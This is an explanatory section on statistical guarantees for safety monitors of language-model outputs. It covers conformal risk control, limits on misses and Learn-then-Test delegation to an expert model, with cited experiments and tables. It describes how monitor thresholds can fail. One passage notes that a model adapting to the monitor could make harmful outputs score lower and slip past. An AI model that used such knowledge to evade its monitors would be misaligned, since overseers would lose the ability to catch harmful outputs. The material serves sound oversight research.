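### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee with fewer examples. It limits the average of a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Suppose the company has n harmless outputs and adds one future output whose score it hasn't seen. If the order of the outputs carries no information (a condition called exchangeability), the future output is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The company assumes the worst, that this output will be a false alarm, and chooses the lowest threshold for which the average loss over all n + 1 is still at most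 ε:

(false alarms in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The table compares this with the rule in Gao's paper for a false positive rate of at most 1%.

| Harmless outputs in the sample | False alarms allowed, conformal risk control | False alarms allowed, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 0 | no usable threshold |
| 299 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 83 |

Conformal risk control allows more flags because it limits only the average false positive rate over all the samples the company might have drawn. With the 99 outputs in the first row, the actual false positive rate would be above 1% for about 37% of such samples. If a company wants confidence in the one threshold it will use, it needs the stricter rule.

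*NL2RCtrl* (2026) lists the method's other requirements. The loss must never rise as the decision rule becomes more cautious, and the most cautious rule must meet the limit in every case. The most cautious rule flags nothing when the loss counts false alarms and flags everything when it counts misses. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that split conformal prediction, an older technique, is a special case of this method and of related high-confidence methods.

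Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both kinds of guarantee on monitors that score a text as a model writes it. Their CRC monitor, which has the average guarantee, raises an alarm the first time the estimated probability of a safe output falls below a fixed threshold. They set that threshold using the lowest score in each safe text, which accounts for the repeated chances of a false alarm.

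In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral 7B solved mathematics problems while another model scored each step. The false alarm rates stayed within the limits on average. The CRC monitor caught more wrong solutions than the version with a high-confidence guarantee, and both raised alarms about halfway through. More complex methods based on sequential statistical tests caught more wrong solutions in some settings, but raised alarms much later.

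The number of catches depended mostly on the score. On one dataset of harmful text, a scorer trained for that task caught nearly everything. On conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful answers, the general safety classifier Llama Guard caught less than 80%, even at the loosest false alarm limits. When the researchers replaced the step-by-step scores in the Mistral test with the model's own word probabilities, the threshold still met its false alarm limit, but the share of errors caught at a 30% false alarm rate fell from over 90% to about 50%. The strictest limit they tested was 5%, which would mean about 500 false alarms a day in the running example.

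### A guarantee against misses

Schirmer and colleagues show how to limit misses instead, by applying the same calculation to harmful examples. To keep the miss rate to 10%, a company needs at least nine such examples for the average guarantee and 29 for 95% confidence. In the running example, 100 random audits a day would find one harmful output every five days, so collecting 29 would take about five months. Planting harmful outputs would be faster, but the guarantee would then apply only to outputs like the planted ones.

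A guaranteed limit on misses can also be useless, even with enough examples, if meeting it requires flagging every output. At a threshold of 0.01, the graded monitor misses 3 of 20 harmful outputs, or 15%. The only threshold that keeps misses to 10% or less is 0.001, which flags all 10,000 outputs. In the mathematics experiment, low limits on misses likewise led to high false alarm rates, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5.

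All these guarantees assume that future outputs resemble the examples. If the company switches to a new model, or the model adapts to the monitor, harmful outputs may score lower than the ones the company used to set the threshold. The miss rate could then be far above the limit even if the false positive rate hasn't changed.

### Testing many thresholds within a budget

Learn-then-Test covers losses that both rise and fall as the threshold changes, but conformal risk control doesn't. For example, a monitor's overall accuracy can improve when it sends a few hard cases to a better model, then get worse when it also sends cases it already judged correctly.

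For each possible threshold, Learn-then-Test tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above the limit. It accepts the threshold only if labelled data give strong enough evidence against that hypothesis. For a loss of 0 or 1, the evidence is strong when so few errors would be unlikely if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. Testing many thresholds would normally increase the chance of accepting a bad one by luck. One solution is to fix the order of the tests in advance and stop at the first threshold that fails. The procedure can then accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

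*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to decide when a monitor that uses little compute should pass a request to one that uses more. The first monitor is a probe on the activations of a small language model, and the second, called the expert, is Gemma 3 27B. Their task is to recognise high-stakes requests, such as those about medical care or causing damage.

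An obvious approach is to ask the expert whenever the probe is unsure, but the expert may be wrong too. In one case, the probe gave a medical scan report a score of 0.05, correctly treating it as low-stakes, while the expert gave it almost 1. The researchers therefore trained a second probe to predict how much the expert would improve the answer:

value of asking = expert's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label.

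For the scan report, this value was −0.95. The system asks the expert only if the predicted value is above a threshold, so it can decide about each request as it arrives. When it could send up to 35% of requests to the expert, it was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than a method that collected requests in batches and sent the most uncertain ones. When the expert was a weak model, usually worse than the probe, the system sent it only about 35% of requests, even though it could send up to 80%.

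Learn-then-Test can guarantee either that the budget is kept or that the accuracy target is met. The researchers used 500 random splits of the data, required at least 80% accuracy, and accepted a 10% chance of falling short.

| | With Learn-then-Test | Without a statistical test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splits where the accuracy fell short | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Splits where the method found a usable threshold | 66% | 99% |
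| Requests sent to the expert | 45% | 21% |

Without the test, the method accepted any threshold whose accuracy on the sample was at least 80%. It then selected those that sent the fewest requests to the expert, and these often reached 80% only by luck. The guarantee more than doubled the use of the expert, and in a third of the splits no threshold passed the test.

The budget guarantee is much easier to obtain. Counting how many outputs a threshold would send to the expert requires no labels, so a company could use its ordinary traffic. If a threshold sends at most 83 of 10,000 sampled outputs, the company can be 95% confident that the long-run share is at most 1%. The share on a single day could still exceed 1% by chance.

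Both guarantees assume that the sample and future requests are independent draws from the same distribution. Neither limits misses, so a monitor could stay within its budget and miss everything. The accuracy guarantee counts misses and false alarms equally, so in these balanced tests an accuracy of 80% would allow the system to miss 40% of high-stakes requests. In the running example, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate. To limit misses with Learn-then-Test, a company would have to test the miss rate on harmful outputs alone, and it would again need at least 29 of them for a 10% limit at 95% confidence.
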